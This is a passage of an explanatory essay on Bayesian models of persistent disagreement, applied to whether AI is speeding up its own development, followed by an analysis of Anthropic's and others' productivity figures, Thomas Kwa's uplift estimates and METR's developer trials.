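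Certainty can also make matters worse if people are certain of different things. In an example by Acemoglu and colleagues, both people are sure that at least 75% of reports are favourable under A. Suppose Ruth thinks the figure under B could be anything up to 25%, while Carl is sure it could not exceed 1%. If 24.5% of reports turn out to be favourable in the long run, Ruth becomes certain of B. Carl thinks that figure impossible in the long run under either state, so he attributes it to luck. A rate of 75% is more likely than a rate of 1% to produce 24.5% by chance, so he becomes certain of A. In this example, they become certain of opposite states only if Carl's ceiling under B is below about 1.2%.

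### Near-agreement in the medium run

Theorem 5, which concerns finite evidence, is more encouraging. For any small gap and any number of further reports, if doubt about the reports is slight enough, Ruth and Carl will almost certainly stay within that gap throughout those further reports once they have seen enough to overcome their priors. This holds for any shape of doubt, including the bands, as long as the standard model without doubt leads to agreement.

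This happens because a small number of reports gives only a rough measure of the frequency. After 100 reports, Carl cannot tell 75% from 73%, because the share he observes could easily be four points away from the true frequency. So, like Ruth, he counts 75 favourable reports in 100 as strong support for A. He starts to doubt what the reports mean only when there are enough of them to show that 73% is wrong.

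The band example shows how long this can take. The table gives Carl's probability for A when exactly 75% of reports are favourable, with the original priors of 1/3 and 2/3 and bands one point wide. From 100 reports onward, Ruth's probability stays above 0.99.

| Reports | Carl's posterior for A | Gap between Ruth and Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.0002 |
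| 5,000 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Carl accepts A within the first 100 reports, holds to it for thousands more and then returns to his prior, even though the share of favourable reports never changes. With expected frequencies of 75.01% and 74.99% and correspondingly tiny doubts, his probability would still be about 0.99 after 200 million reports, which is agreement in practice.

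Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a calculation in which disagreement returns much sooner. They use the band model with the same two priors and set both the width of the bands and the probability of uninformative reports to 1/m. At m = 1,000, people know the frequencies to about three digits. The disagreement they expect shrinks at first, then starts to grow rapidly after about 30 reports and approaches 5/9, the expected gap calculated for Ruth earlier. In this model, disagreement returns this early only if the expected frequencies are about 30 points apart, such as 90% and 60%. If they were 75% and 73%, its return would take several thousand reports even at m = 1,000.

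Theorem 5 does not help people with substantial doubt. Suppose Carl has the t-distribution from the table of tails, with a typical error of ten points. A frequency of 90% can never give him more than 2.6 to 1, and the first hundred reports take him almost to that limit, so he and Ruth have no long period of near-agreement.

### Objections to the model

A critic could object that Acemoglu and colleagues chose the shape of the doubt so that agreement would fail. The shape does make a very large difference. In every row of the next table, Ruth and Carl both start at 1/2, Ruth expects 75% and 25%, Carl expects 73% and 27%, and 75% of reports are favourable. Only the shape of Carl's doubt changes between rows, and Ruth becomes nearly certain of A in all of them.

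| Shape of Carl's doubt | Carl's final probability for A |
|---|---|
| Normal curve with a standard deviation of one point | 1 for practical purposes |
| Pareto tails with α = 2 | 0.998 |
| Narrow band, and equally low curves for both states elsewhere | 0.5 |
| Narrow band, and a belief that surprising reports are probably misleading | 0.01 |

The last row follows an example from the 2006 version, with a 1% probability for the main kind of surprise. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a person who thinks that if she is wrong about the signals, they are more likely to point the wrong way than to be merely inaccurate. Carl then takes a surprising 75% as evidence for B, and he and Ruth reach opposite conclusions, each nearly certain.

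Acemoglu and colleagues accept that choosing small probabilities allows more freedom than setting them to zero. But the standard model is also a choice, and they argue that one may replace small probabilities with zeros only after checking that people would behave in nearly the same way. It is also hard to see how anyone could find out which row describes a real person. Ruth has probably never considered how much less likely one frequency is than another when she thinks both are nearly impossible. The objection weakens the result by removing any presumption that slight doubt leads to large disagreement, but it gives no reason to presume agreement.

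Another objection is that there will never be endless reports about AI, and perhaps not even a hundred independent ones. This makes the limit less relevant, and Theorem 5 implies that people with slight doubts would not yet have seen enough reports for those doubts to divide them. However, scarce evidence does not produce agreement either. Even in the standard case, Ruth and Carl were still far apart after ten reports, only because their priors differed.

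The reports are also not independent, but the model already accounts for part of this problem. If every company exaggerates to the same unknown degree, all the reports share a bias, which the model can represent as uncertainty about the long-run frequency. The model assumes that the order of the signals carries no information, which is called *exchangeability*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this is equivalent to assuming that the signals are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

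Exchangeability fails when reports come in clusters. Suppose 100 reports cover ten product launches, with ten identical write-ups of each, and 60 of the reports are favourable. Someone who counts 100 signals gets a likelihood ratio of 3.5 billion in the standard case. Someone who counts ten signals, six of them favourable, gets 9. If both started with a probability of 0.1 for A, the first is now practically certain of A and the second is at 0.5. So people who have the same prior and read each independent report in the same way can still disagree about A, because they disagree about which reports are independent.

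Companies also change what they measure and publish over time, and the state itself may change if AI begins to speed up its own development partway through the sequence. Suppose 25% of reports are favourable for five years and 75% for the next five. The model counts only the total of 50%, which is evidence for neither state. Ruth and Carl would notice the change, but she might think companies had become keener to advertise, while he might think A had become true.

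A more realistic model, in which the process changes over time, would not necessarily restore agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues point to work by the economist Mordecai Kurz in which people agree about long-run frequencies, but their beliefs still fail to converge because the world changes. They also expect their own results to carry over to a wide range of standard statistical models, though these still assume a fixed process. If people rule out the process that produces their data, a 1966 theorem by Robert Berk implies that their beliefs may never settle. A changing process therefore alters the form of the result more than it weakens it, and the simple formulas for the limiting gap no longer apply.

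Finally, the state may one day become directly visible. If Ruth and Carl were certain that some future event could happen only under A, that event would settle the matter when it occurred. This would limit how long their disagreement could last but would not make them agree beforehand. In the trading example, the asset's final payout reveals the state, yet Carl still prefers to wait for the signals before he buys.

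Repeated payouts would help more. An investor who has watched many assets pay out can compare each payout with the news that came before it, and so learn what news looks like in each state. Ruth and Carl have one unresolved question and no similar settled cases to learn from. It is also unclear what a payout would be in their case. To see directly whether AI is speeding up its own development, they would have to compare actual progress with the progress people would have made without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

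## Doubt about the source, and evidence with more than one explanation

So far, Ruth and Carl have been unsure what share of reports to expect, but for no particular reason. People who distrust company reports usually do so because the company may want to look good. This more ordinary doubt can also stop two people from ever agreeing, and that result does not depend on the shape of their probability curves.

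### A developer that may be candid or promotional

Suppose a single developer writes all the reports. The table gives the share of its reports that describe strong progress. A promotional developer describes its progress as strong in 90% of its reports, whatever the facts.

| | Candid developer | Promotional developer |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 90% | 90% |
| B holds | 20% | 90% |

Ruth and Carl agree on every number in the table, and this time both start with a probability of 0.5 for A. They disagree only about whether the developer is candid. Carl gives this a probability of 0.9 and Ruth gives it 0.3. Both think the developer's candour has nothing to do with which state holds.

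Reports then arrive indefinitely, and 90% of them describe strong progress. This share rules out only one of the four cases, a candid developer under B. A 90% share was certain under A, but under B it would occur only if the developer was promotional. Carl had put the probability of that at 0.1 and Ruth at 0.7. Carl's odds of A therefore rise tenfold, bringing his probability of A to about 0.91. Ruth's odds rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, bringing hers to about 0.59. Further reports don't change either probability, because the three remaining cases all predict a 90% share.

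They reach these positions almost immediately. If nine of the first ten reports describe strong progress, that result is about 95,000 times more likely under A than under B with a candid developer, so the next million reports add almost nothing.

The reports also lower both people's trust in the developer, because the reports rule out a case in which the developer was candid. Carl's trust falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and Ruth's from 0.3 to 0.18. Carl and Ruth end up disagreeing slightly more about the developer than they did at the start, and much more about A.

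This disagreement shrinks as the doubt behind it shrinks, unlike the one that Acemoglu and colleagues constructed. If Carl's trust were 0.999 and Ruth's 0.99, their final probabilities for A would be 0.999 and 0.99. The disagreement also arises only when the reports point to A. If only 20% of reports described strong progress, both would become certain of B, because only a candid developer would write so few, and only if B were true.

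Reports from more developers would help if each developer were candid or promotional independently of the others. Under B, Carl would then expect 27% of all reports to describe strong progress, and Ruth would expect 69%. If the rate stayed at 90% across many developers, it would fit neither figure, so both would conclude that A holds. But if the same commercial pressure makes all developers promotional together, reports from a thousand developers are no more useful as evidence than a report from one.

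### Judging a source by one's own reasoning

Ruth and Carl have no way to check how candid the developer is. If they had independent knowledge of AI progress, they could compare it with the reports and learn how far to trust them. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) study people who do this and find that a slight bias in their own reasoning can lead them to trust very different sources.

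In their model, people face a series of questions, such as whether masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learn the answers. On each question, a person has her own reasoning, which may come from logic or direct experience, and hears reports from one or more sources. A source's *accuracy* is the correlation between its reports and the truth. If she had no reasoning of her own, she would never change her belief about a source's accuracy, however many reports she heard. If her reasoning is unbiased, she eventually learns every source's accuracy exactly, even if her reasoning is very noisy, because the noise averages out over many questions.

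Gentzkow and colleagues assume that her reasoning leans slightly towards one side in politics and that she is certain it doesn't. Let a be the accuracy of her reasoning and b its bias, meaning its correlation with her side's position once the truth is taken out. Let α and β be the same two quantities for a source. Over many questions she sees that her reasoning and the source's reports have a correlation of aα + bβ. Since she believes that b is zero, she divides by a to find the source's accuracy, and gets

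trust in the source = α + bβ/a

The error, bβ/a, can be large even when b is small, because a may be small too. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a correlation of 0.06 with her reasoning. A partisan source on her side, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, has a correlation of 0.065. She therefore trusts the partisan source at 0.65 and the neutral one at 0.6, although the neutral one is twice as accurate. Someone who leans equally far the other way also trusts the neutral source at 0.6, but he trusts the partisan one at −0.05, so it is worthless to him.

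The amplification depends on how large the bias is compared with the accuracy of the person's reasoning. If a were 0.5 in the example, her trust in the partisan source would be only 0.37. The amplification is therefore strongest on subjects that people can barely judge for themselves.

If every source is unbiased and each person follows the one she trusts most, the people in the model don't disagree, because they all choose the same source and trust it equally. If there are completely partisan sources on both sides, and people's bias is nearly as large as their accuracy, each person follows a source on her own side and disagreement reaches its maximum. Making everyone listen to all the sources can reduce disagreement, increase it or leave it unchanged. People who are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is can become overconfident in it. They see correlations that would be impossible if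 their reasoning were both unbiased and as weak as it really is, so they conclude that it must be better than they thought.

Gentzkow and colleagues assume that people are certain they are unbiased. That may be unrealistic, but their main results survive if people allow for a small bias. The researchers also point out that a person has to trust something. Without significant faith in some yardstick, she could never rule out that a given source was perfectly accurate, worthless or perfectly misleading. The trouble here arises because her prior gives zero probability to the bias she actually has, whereas in the 2016 model it arose from giving positive probability to possibilities that had been given none.

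### Using the same evidence twice

In *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) propose that people follow Bayes' rule with one exception. They judge an expert's credibility using beliefs that the expert's statements have already changed, while the rule requires the beliefs they held beforehand. Cheng and Hsiaw call this *pre-screening*. People count the same data twice, first to decide how far to trust the expert and then, with that new level of trust, to learn about the world.

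An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Two developers each have a 0.5 probability of being credible. A credible developer's reports are right 90% of the time, and other developers' reports are right half the time. One developer publishes five reports in favour of A, and the other five in favour of B. Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly ends up giving A a probability of 0.5 whichever set of reports comes first, because the two sets cancel.

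Suppose Carl pre-screens and hears the developer that favours A first. Its five reports all agree, which would be unlikely if they were coin tosses, so he raises its credibility to 0.90. He then rereads the reports as though he had trusted the developer that much from the start, and reaches odds of about 180 to 1 for A, whereas Bayes' rule would give about 20 to 1. When the other developer contradicts what he firmly believes, he cuts its credibility to about 0.1 and largely ignores its reports. He ends with a probability of 0.98 for A. If Ruth makes the same mistake but hears the developers in the opposite order, she ends at 0.02.

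Ruth and Carl had the same priors, saw the same ten reports and made the same error, so they disagreed only because they saw the reports in a different order. Hsiaw and Cheng therefore predicted in an earlier draft that first impressions of an expert's credibility lead to long-lasting disagreement, and that too little trust is hard to undo.

### Evidence that depends on a side question

*Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) shows that people can also read the same evidence in opposite ways, without making any mistake, when its meaning depends on a side question.

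Their main example is whether the death penalty deters murder. Suppose that, where it does deter, it prevents one in ten of the increases in the murder rate that would otherwise have occurred. The side question is why some places adopt it. If they do so because murder is rising, the murder rate would have gone up in 80% of them without it. If they do so for unrelated political reasons, the rate would have gone up in only 10%. This gives the probability that the murder rate rises in a place that adopts the death penalty:

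| | Adopted because murder is rising | Adopted for political reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It deters | 72% | 9% |
| It does not deter | 80% | 10% |

Suppose a study finds that the murder rate rose in one place that adopted the death penalty and fell in another. If places adopt the penalty because murder is rising, one rise in two is fewer than expected, so the study is evidence of deterrence (this result has a probability of 0.40 if the penalty deters murder and 0.32 if it doesn't). If they adopt it for political reasons, one rise in two is more than expected, so the study is evidence against deterrence (0.16 if the penalty deters murder and 0.18 if it doesn't). Benoît and Dubra call this kind of signal *equivocal*.

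Two people who both use Bayes' rule correctly start out giving deterrence a probability of 50%. One puts the probability that adoption was a response to rising murder at 17.1%, and the other puts it at 1.3%. After the study, their probabilities for deterrence are 50.1% and 47.9%. After another study with the same result, they are 53.0% and 46.2%.

Even if two people move apart, a whole population may not. If people's views on the side question had nothing to do with their views on deterrence, as many pairs would move together as apart. Benoît and Dubra prove that people who share a body of evidence will split over new evidence if it is equivocal and similar to what they have already seen. This happens because those who read the earlier evidence as favourable now believe in deterrence, and will read the next study as favourable too. Experts are especially prone to this, since they know the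 same evidence. Unfamiliar evidence that depends on a different side question doesn't cause this split.

However, the model doesn't produce lasting disagreement. The four cases in the table have different long-run frequencies, so unlimited data would reveal both the effect of the death penalty and the reason for adopting it. This may take a lot of data, since telling 9% from 10% with odds of 100 to 1 would typically require results from about 8,000 places. But in the developer's example, three of the four cases have the same frequency, so no amount of data can separate them.

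Benoît and Dubra conclude that more evidence on the main question may be less useful than evidence on the side question, which here is whether to trust the developer. If an audit persuaded Ruth to trust the developer at 0.9, as Carl does, the reports would bring them both to 0.91. If it persuaded Carl to share Ruth's distrust, they would agree at 0.59.

### Several causes behind one result

Sometimes the side question is a rival explanation. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2019) gives the example of sluggish growth after a government stimulus. A neoclassical economist concludes that stimulus doesn't work, while a Keynesian concludes that the economy was weaker than anyone had thought. Economic output depends on at least these two unknowns, and each economist uses it to learn about a different one.

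Their basic model might apply to AI as follows. AI help with research and extra computing power can each produce an advance in a new system. AI help does so in 80% of new systems if it is strong and in 20% if it is weak. Computing power does so in 70% if it is strong and in 30% if it is weak. Outsiders see only whether a system contains zero, one or two advances. Two advances suggest that both causes are strong and zero suggest that both are weak, but a single advance could have come from either.

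Carl is nearly sure that AI help is strong and computing power weak, so when a system has only one advance, he credits it to AI. Ruth is nearly sure of the reverse and credits it to computing power. If Carl is right, 24% of systems have two advances, 62% have one and 14% have none. If Ruth is right, 14% have two and 24% have none. Someone who kept track of all four combinations of strong and weak causes would therefore find out who was right. If it was Carl, the evidence from 100 systems would typically favour his combination over Ruth's by about 200 to 1.

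Loh and Phelan argue that keeping track of combinations is too demanding when there are many unknowns. The people they describe remember only two numbers, the probability that AI help is strong and the probability that computing power is strong, and treat them as independent. They therefore lose what the single advances show most clearly, that one cause is probably strong and the other weak. Each single advance lowers Ruth's probability that AI help is strong. The surplus of systems with two advances raises it again, but by less, so she grows more and more confident in the wrong answer.

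Loh and Phelan prove that beliefs converge to the truth if equivocal results are rare, but may not if such results are common. When beliefs don't converge to the truth, an arbitrarily small initial difference can lead to permanent disagreement. Two people with the same priors can also settle on the same false answer.

When there is more than one unknown, people can move apart without making this error. Suppose AI help and computing power had identical effects, so that endless data showed that exactly one of them was strong but could never show which. Carl starts with a probability of 0.6 that AI help is strong and 0.4 that computing power is, and Ruth starts with these numbers reversed. Both correctly track the probability of each combination. Carl ends at 0.69 and 0.31, and Ruth at 0.31 and 0.69. They have moved apart on both questions, although they agreed throughout on what the data meant.

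Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, studies this kind of divergence in general. Earlier work had shown that if two people agree on how to interpret shared evidence about a single unknown, it can't push one person's belief up and the other's down. Danenberg finds that with several unknowns, shared evidence can move their beliefs about each one in opposite directions, even after infinitely many signals. But the two people can't move apart on every question that combines the unknowns. In the example, Ruth and Carl both become certain that exactly one cause is strong.

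### Why each person may expect the other to come round

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under certain conditions, people with different priors should expect more evidence to bring them closer together, despite the many ways they could disagree.

Ruth can't expect evidence to move her own belief in a particular direction on average, because the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her present belief. If she expected the next report to make her more confident of A on average, she should already be more confident. But she can expect Carl's belief to move in a particular direction. Suppose they have their original priors of 0.1 and 0.9 for A and are about to see one signal.

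| Signal | Carl's average posterior for A, as Ruth expects it | Gap that Ruth expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Favourable 75% of the time under A, 25% under B | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Favourable 90% of the time under A, 10% under B | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Reveals the state | 0.10 | 0 |

Ruth thinks A is probably false, so she expects unfavourable signals that will lower Carl's probability for A. The more informative the signal, the closer she expects him to come to her own prior. Carl likewise expects Ruth's probability to rise toward his, so both expect the gap to narrow. The theorem is only about what each expects on average before seeing the signal, and a particular signal can still widen the gap. If they began at 0.1 and 0.5, one favourable signal of the weaker kind would take them to 0.25 and 0.75, widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.5.

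This result is the reverse of the one in the 2016 paper, where Ruth expected a gap of 1/3 to grow to 5/9. The results differ because Kartik and colleagues assume that both people have the same likelihoods, so Ruth forecasts the signal with the same probabilities Carl uses to interpret it. In the 2016 example, she forecasts a frequency of 75% or 25%, and both are uninformative under Carl's own curves.

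The theorem can still hold when people doubt the signals. Suppose that Ruth and Carl are unsure about the long-run frequency but have identical curves for it. They then agree on how probable any sequence of reports is under A, and on how probable it is under B, so they share their likelihoods. With only two states, Kartik and colleagues' other conditions hold automatically. Each person therefore expects more reports to narrow the gap, although Acemoglu and colleagues showed that it never closes completely. Someone can expect evidence to widen a disagreement over A and B only if the two people interpret that evidence differently.

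The developer's reports meet this description. Ruth and Carl agree about what a candid or a promotional developer would write, but under B, Carl gives a probability of 0.1 to the 90% figure continuing indefinitely, and Ruth gives it 0.7. They start out agreeing about A, yet Carl expects an average gap of 0.18 between them after endless reports, and Ruth expects 0.27.

The theorem still doesn't apply if candour is made part of the state so that Ruth and Carl share likelihoods again. With more than two states, it also requires one person's prior to lean consistently towards the higher states, in an order that puts B below A. Compared with Carl, Ruth gives less probability to B with a candid developer (0.15 against 0.45), more to B with a promotional one (0.35 against 0.05), and the same to A, so her prior doesn't lean consistently in either direction.

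### What each model needs

The models rest on different assumptions, so the same lasting dispute could need quite different remedies depending on which model fits. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, for example, more reports may not persuade someone who has already decided that their source isn't credible.

| Model | What it needs to produce disagreement | What would end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
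| The candid or promotional developer | Different levels of trust, and a kind of developer whose reports look the same under A and B | Evidence about the developer's candour that both accept |
| Gentzkow and colleagues | Biased sources, and people who wrongly think their own weak reasoning is unbiased | An unbiased yardstick, even a noisy one |
| Cheng and Hsiaw | People who use the same data twice, and who meet the evidence in different orders | Judging the expert and the question together, using each piece of evidence once |
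| Benoît and Dubra | Equivocal evidence, and different information about a side question | Evidence on the side question, or a very large amount on the main one |
| Loh and Phelan | Frequent equivocal results, and people who ignore the link between their beliefs about different causes | Results that show each cause separately, or keeping track of combinations |
| Danenberg | Several unknowns that the shared data can't tell apart | Data that distinguish every combination of the unknowns |

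## Company claims about productivity

So far, Ruth and Carl have sorted reports into favourable and unfavourable ones. AI companies also publish numbers, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They cover how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, how much code each engineer adds and how much of the company's research Claude leads. These figures are only indirect evidence of self-acceleration, because a company could write far more code without improving its models any faster.

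### What the developers report

| Period | Anthropic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | over 80% | Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with the years up to 2024 |
| August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| September 2026 | over 90% | Claude's share of contributions to the codebase |
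| July to September 2026 | over 45 times | Daily volume of code per engineer, compared with 2024 |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Merging means adding a change to the company's shared code. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in generated files that no person typed. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google has put AI's share of its new code at 75%.

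Shares like these don't show how much more code a company produces. If Anthropic's engineers had kept writing as much code by hand as before, an 80% share would mean that total output had risen fivefold. If Claude had only replaced code they used to write, output would be unchanged. The eightfold figure is more useful because it measures the amount of code.

The 26% figure is from September 2026, up from below 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rated its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or at least one level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic built the index from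 internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and used its own models to make the ratings.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of the time researchers used to spend, and Claude had cut that time to zero and changed nothing else, researchers would be about 1.35 times as productive (1/0.74). The true gain could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since supervising it takes time.

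OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

The last two figures in the table come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its public share offering. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, also from the filing, that since April 2026 the Claude usage of Anthropic's staff, valued at customer prices, has been worth more than their pay excluding stock. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes,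 so nobody can tell whether Claude's share rose between May and September. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies about *uplift*, which is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, which some of his colleagues disagree with, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

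Kwa assumes that research output depends on two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking and writing. He also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that AI gives no help at all outside coding. In the simplest standard model of production, known as Cobb-Douglas,

uplift = M^s

where M is the factor by which code output has risen and s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

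The uplift depends on s, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. It would be exactly 2 if that share was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

He does vary the assumption about how far code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and high for butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. Researchers in the model divide their time in the most productive way, so σ affects how much time they spend coding.

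| σ | Code produced per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding far more productive. If code replaces other work easily, they will have moved towards coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e² (about 7.39), and 8 happens to be close. Kwa can also rule out σ = 0, because then no speedup in coding could more than double the amount of code.

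In another version, AI helps less with the code that matters most. For example, if it makes researchers 22.6 times faster at low-stakes code, it makes them 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code. For mixtures of the two that Kwa considers plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

### Whether the lines are worth as much as before

All these results treat a line of code written in 2026 as equal to an older one. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

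Kwa considers three ways in which the uplift could be below 2. The first is verbosity, since AI may use more lines for the same task. His estimate comes from a 2025 METR trial, in which developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines (a 95% confidence interval from only ten people). Adjusted by a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's code output rose by a factor of 4.4, and the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity matters much more than this, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times a quarter later, even though AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier.

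People may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. And researchers may code with AI because they enjoy it, even when other work would be more useful. This last possibility could undermine the whole derivation, which infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it.

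Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. A speedup of only 1.3 there would raise the basic figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but he objects to how much a single metric changed Kwa's opinion. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose, and that perhaps half of what remains has very little value. Real code output would then have risen only about 2.5 times, and he says the argument then fails. The basic formula would give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter which people are counted in the average. Both accept the eightfold figure, but they disagree about how easily it could arise without a doubling of research output.

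In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Kwa points out that this is compatible with his higher-sounding assessment, because progress also depends on computing power. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would then multiply the pace by 1.77, and doubling it would take an uplift of about 3.5.

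Kwa's method holds up less well with the later 45-fold figure. If the prospectus measures the same thing as the earlier report, the basic formula now gives an uplift of 6.7, and the convenient cancellation near 8 no longer holds. Values of σ from 0.5 to 2 give uplifts from 3.7 to 12.2. Even if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend all of it, they must produce at least 22.5 times as much code per hour as before AI. Kwa had treated a 23-fold speedup as about the limit of what was believable.

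Carl might conclude that AI has become far more useful since June, while Ruth might conclude that lines of code no longer measure useful work, much as the weapons inspectors began to doubt their instruments when they found residue everywhere.

### More code, but not many more releases

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

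In a rough comparison with Kwa's formula, if 2.8 times the coding activity yields 1.3 times the releases, the exponent s is about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and eight times the code would give an uplift of 1.7, below Kwa's threshold. But the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase, which is the top of a range. If the typical increase were a doubling, the exponent would be 0.38 and the uplift 2.2, above the threshold.

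Neither number can be applied to Anthropic with much confidence. A count of releases doesn't capture how much each one contains, which may have grown. Much of an AI company's code runs experiments and never becomes a product, so research could speed up without any increase in software releases. Still, the gap between activity and releases makes it more plausible that the amount of code can multiply while useful output grows slowly, which must be true for Ruth to discount the eightfold figure.

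Anthropic says that human review similarly became a new bottleneck in its own work as the amount of code grew. The company connects this with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. A later Anthropic study, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

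Some extra work is still valuable. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, nobody would have done it. The engineers therefore benefited from having fewer errors, which might be worth much less to them than four years of their time.

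### How far to trust what people say about their own work

Instead of counting lines of code, companies can ask people how much more they get done. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they did only because AI had made it easier. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower.

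The METR trial from which Kwa took his verbosity estimate is one reason for caution. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers defined the tasks and made their estimates before they knew which group each task was in, so a habit of underestimating would affect both groups alike.

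The developers were 19% slower when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's researchers found evidence against other explanations for the slowdown, including developers working harder on the tasks without AI to outperform it. Developers also added 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. The researchers regard that number as too noisy to mean much, but in this trial developers seem to have written more code while taking longer.

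The result applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to people working on mature projects that they knew well. METR's follow-up, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), suggests that more recent models do speed developers up materially. METR can't say by how much, because the method no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up.

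Suppose AI would cut one of a developer's tasks from ten hours to one and another from two hours to one. If she keeps the first out of the trial because she might have to do it by hand, the trial will show a twofold speedup, though the speedup across both tasks would be sixfold. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the raw data indicate. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time taken on each task no longer shows how much they accomplish in a day.

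The 2025 trial thus can't show how large the uplift is now, but it did find that developers overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold median by the same factor gives about 2.8, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, because there is no evidence that people overestimate by the same factor when they have better tools and another year of practice.

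In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast and producing between 1.4 and 2 times the value, depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that they had produced 1.3 times the value. The trial was running that month, and its developers' measured productivity had fallen. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so this doesn't prove that the respondents misremember, and METR gives only tentative reasons for doubting the size of their answers.

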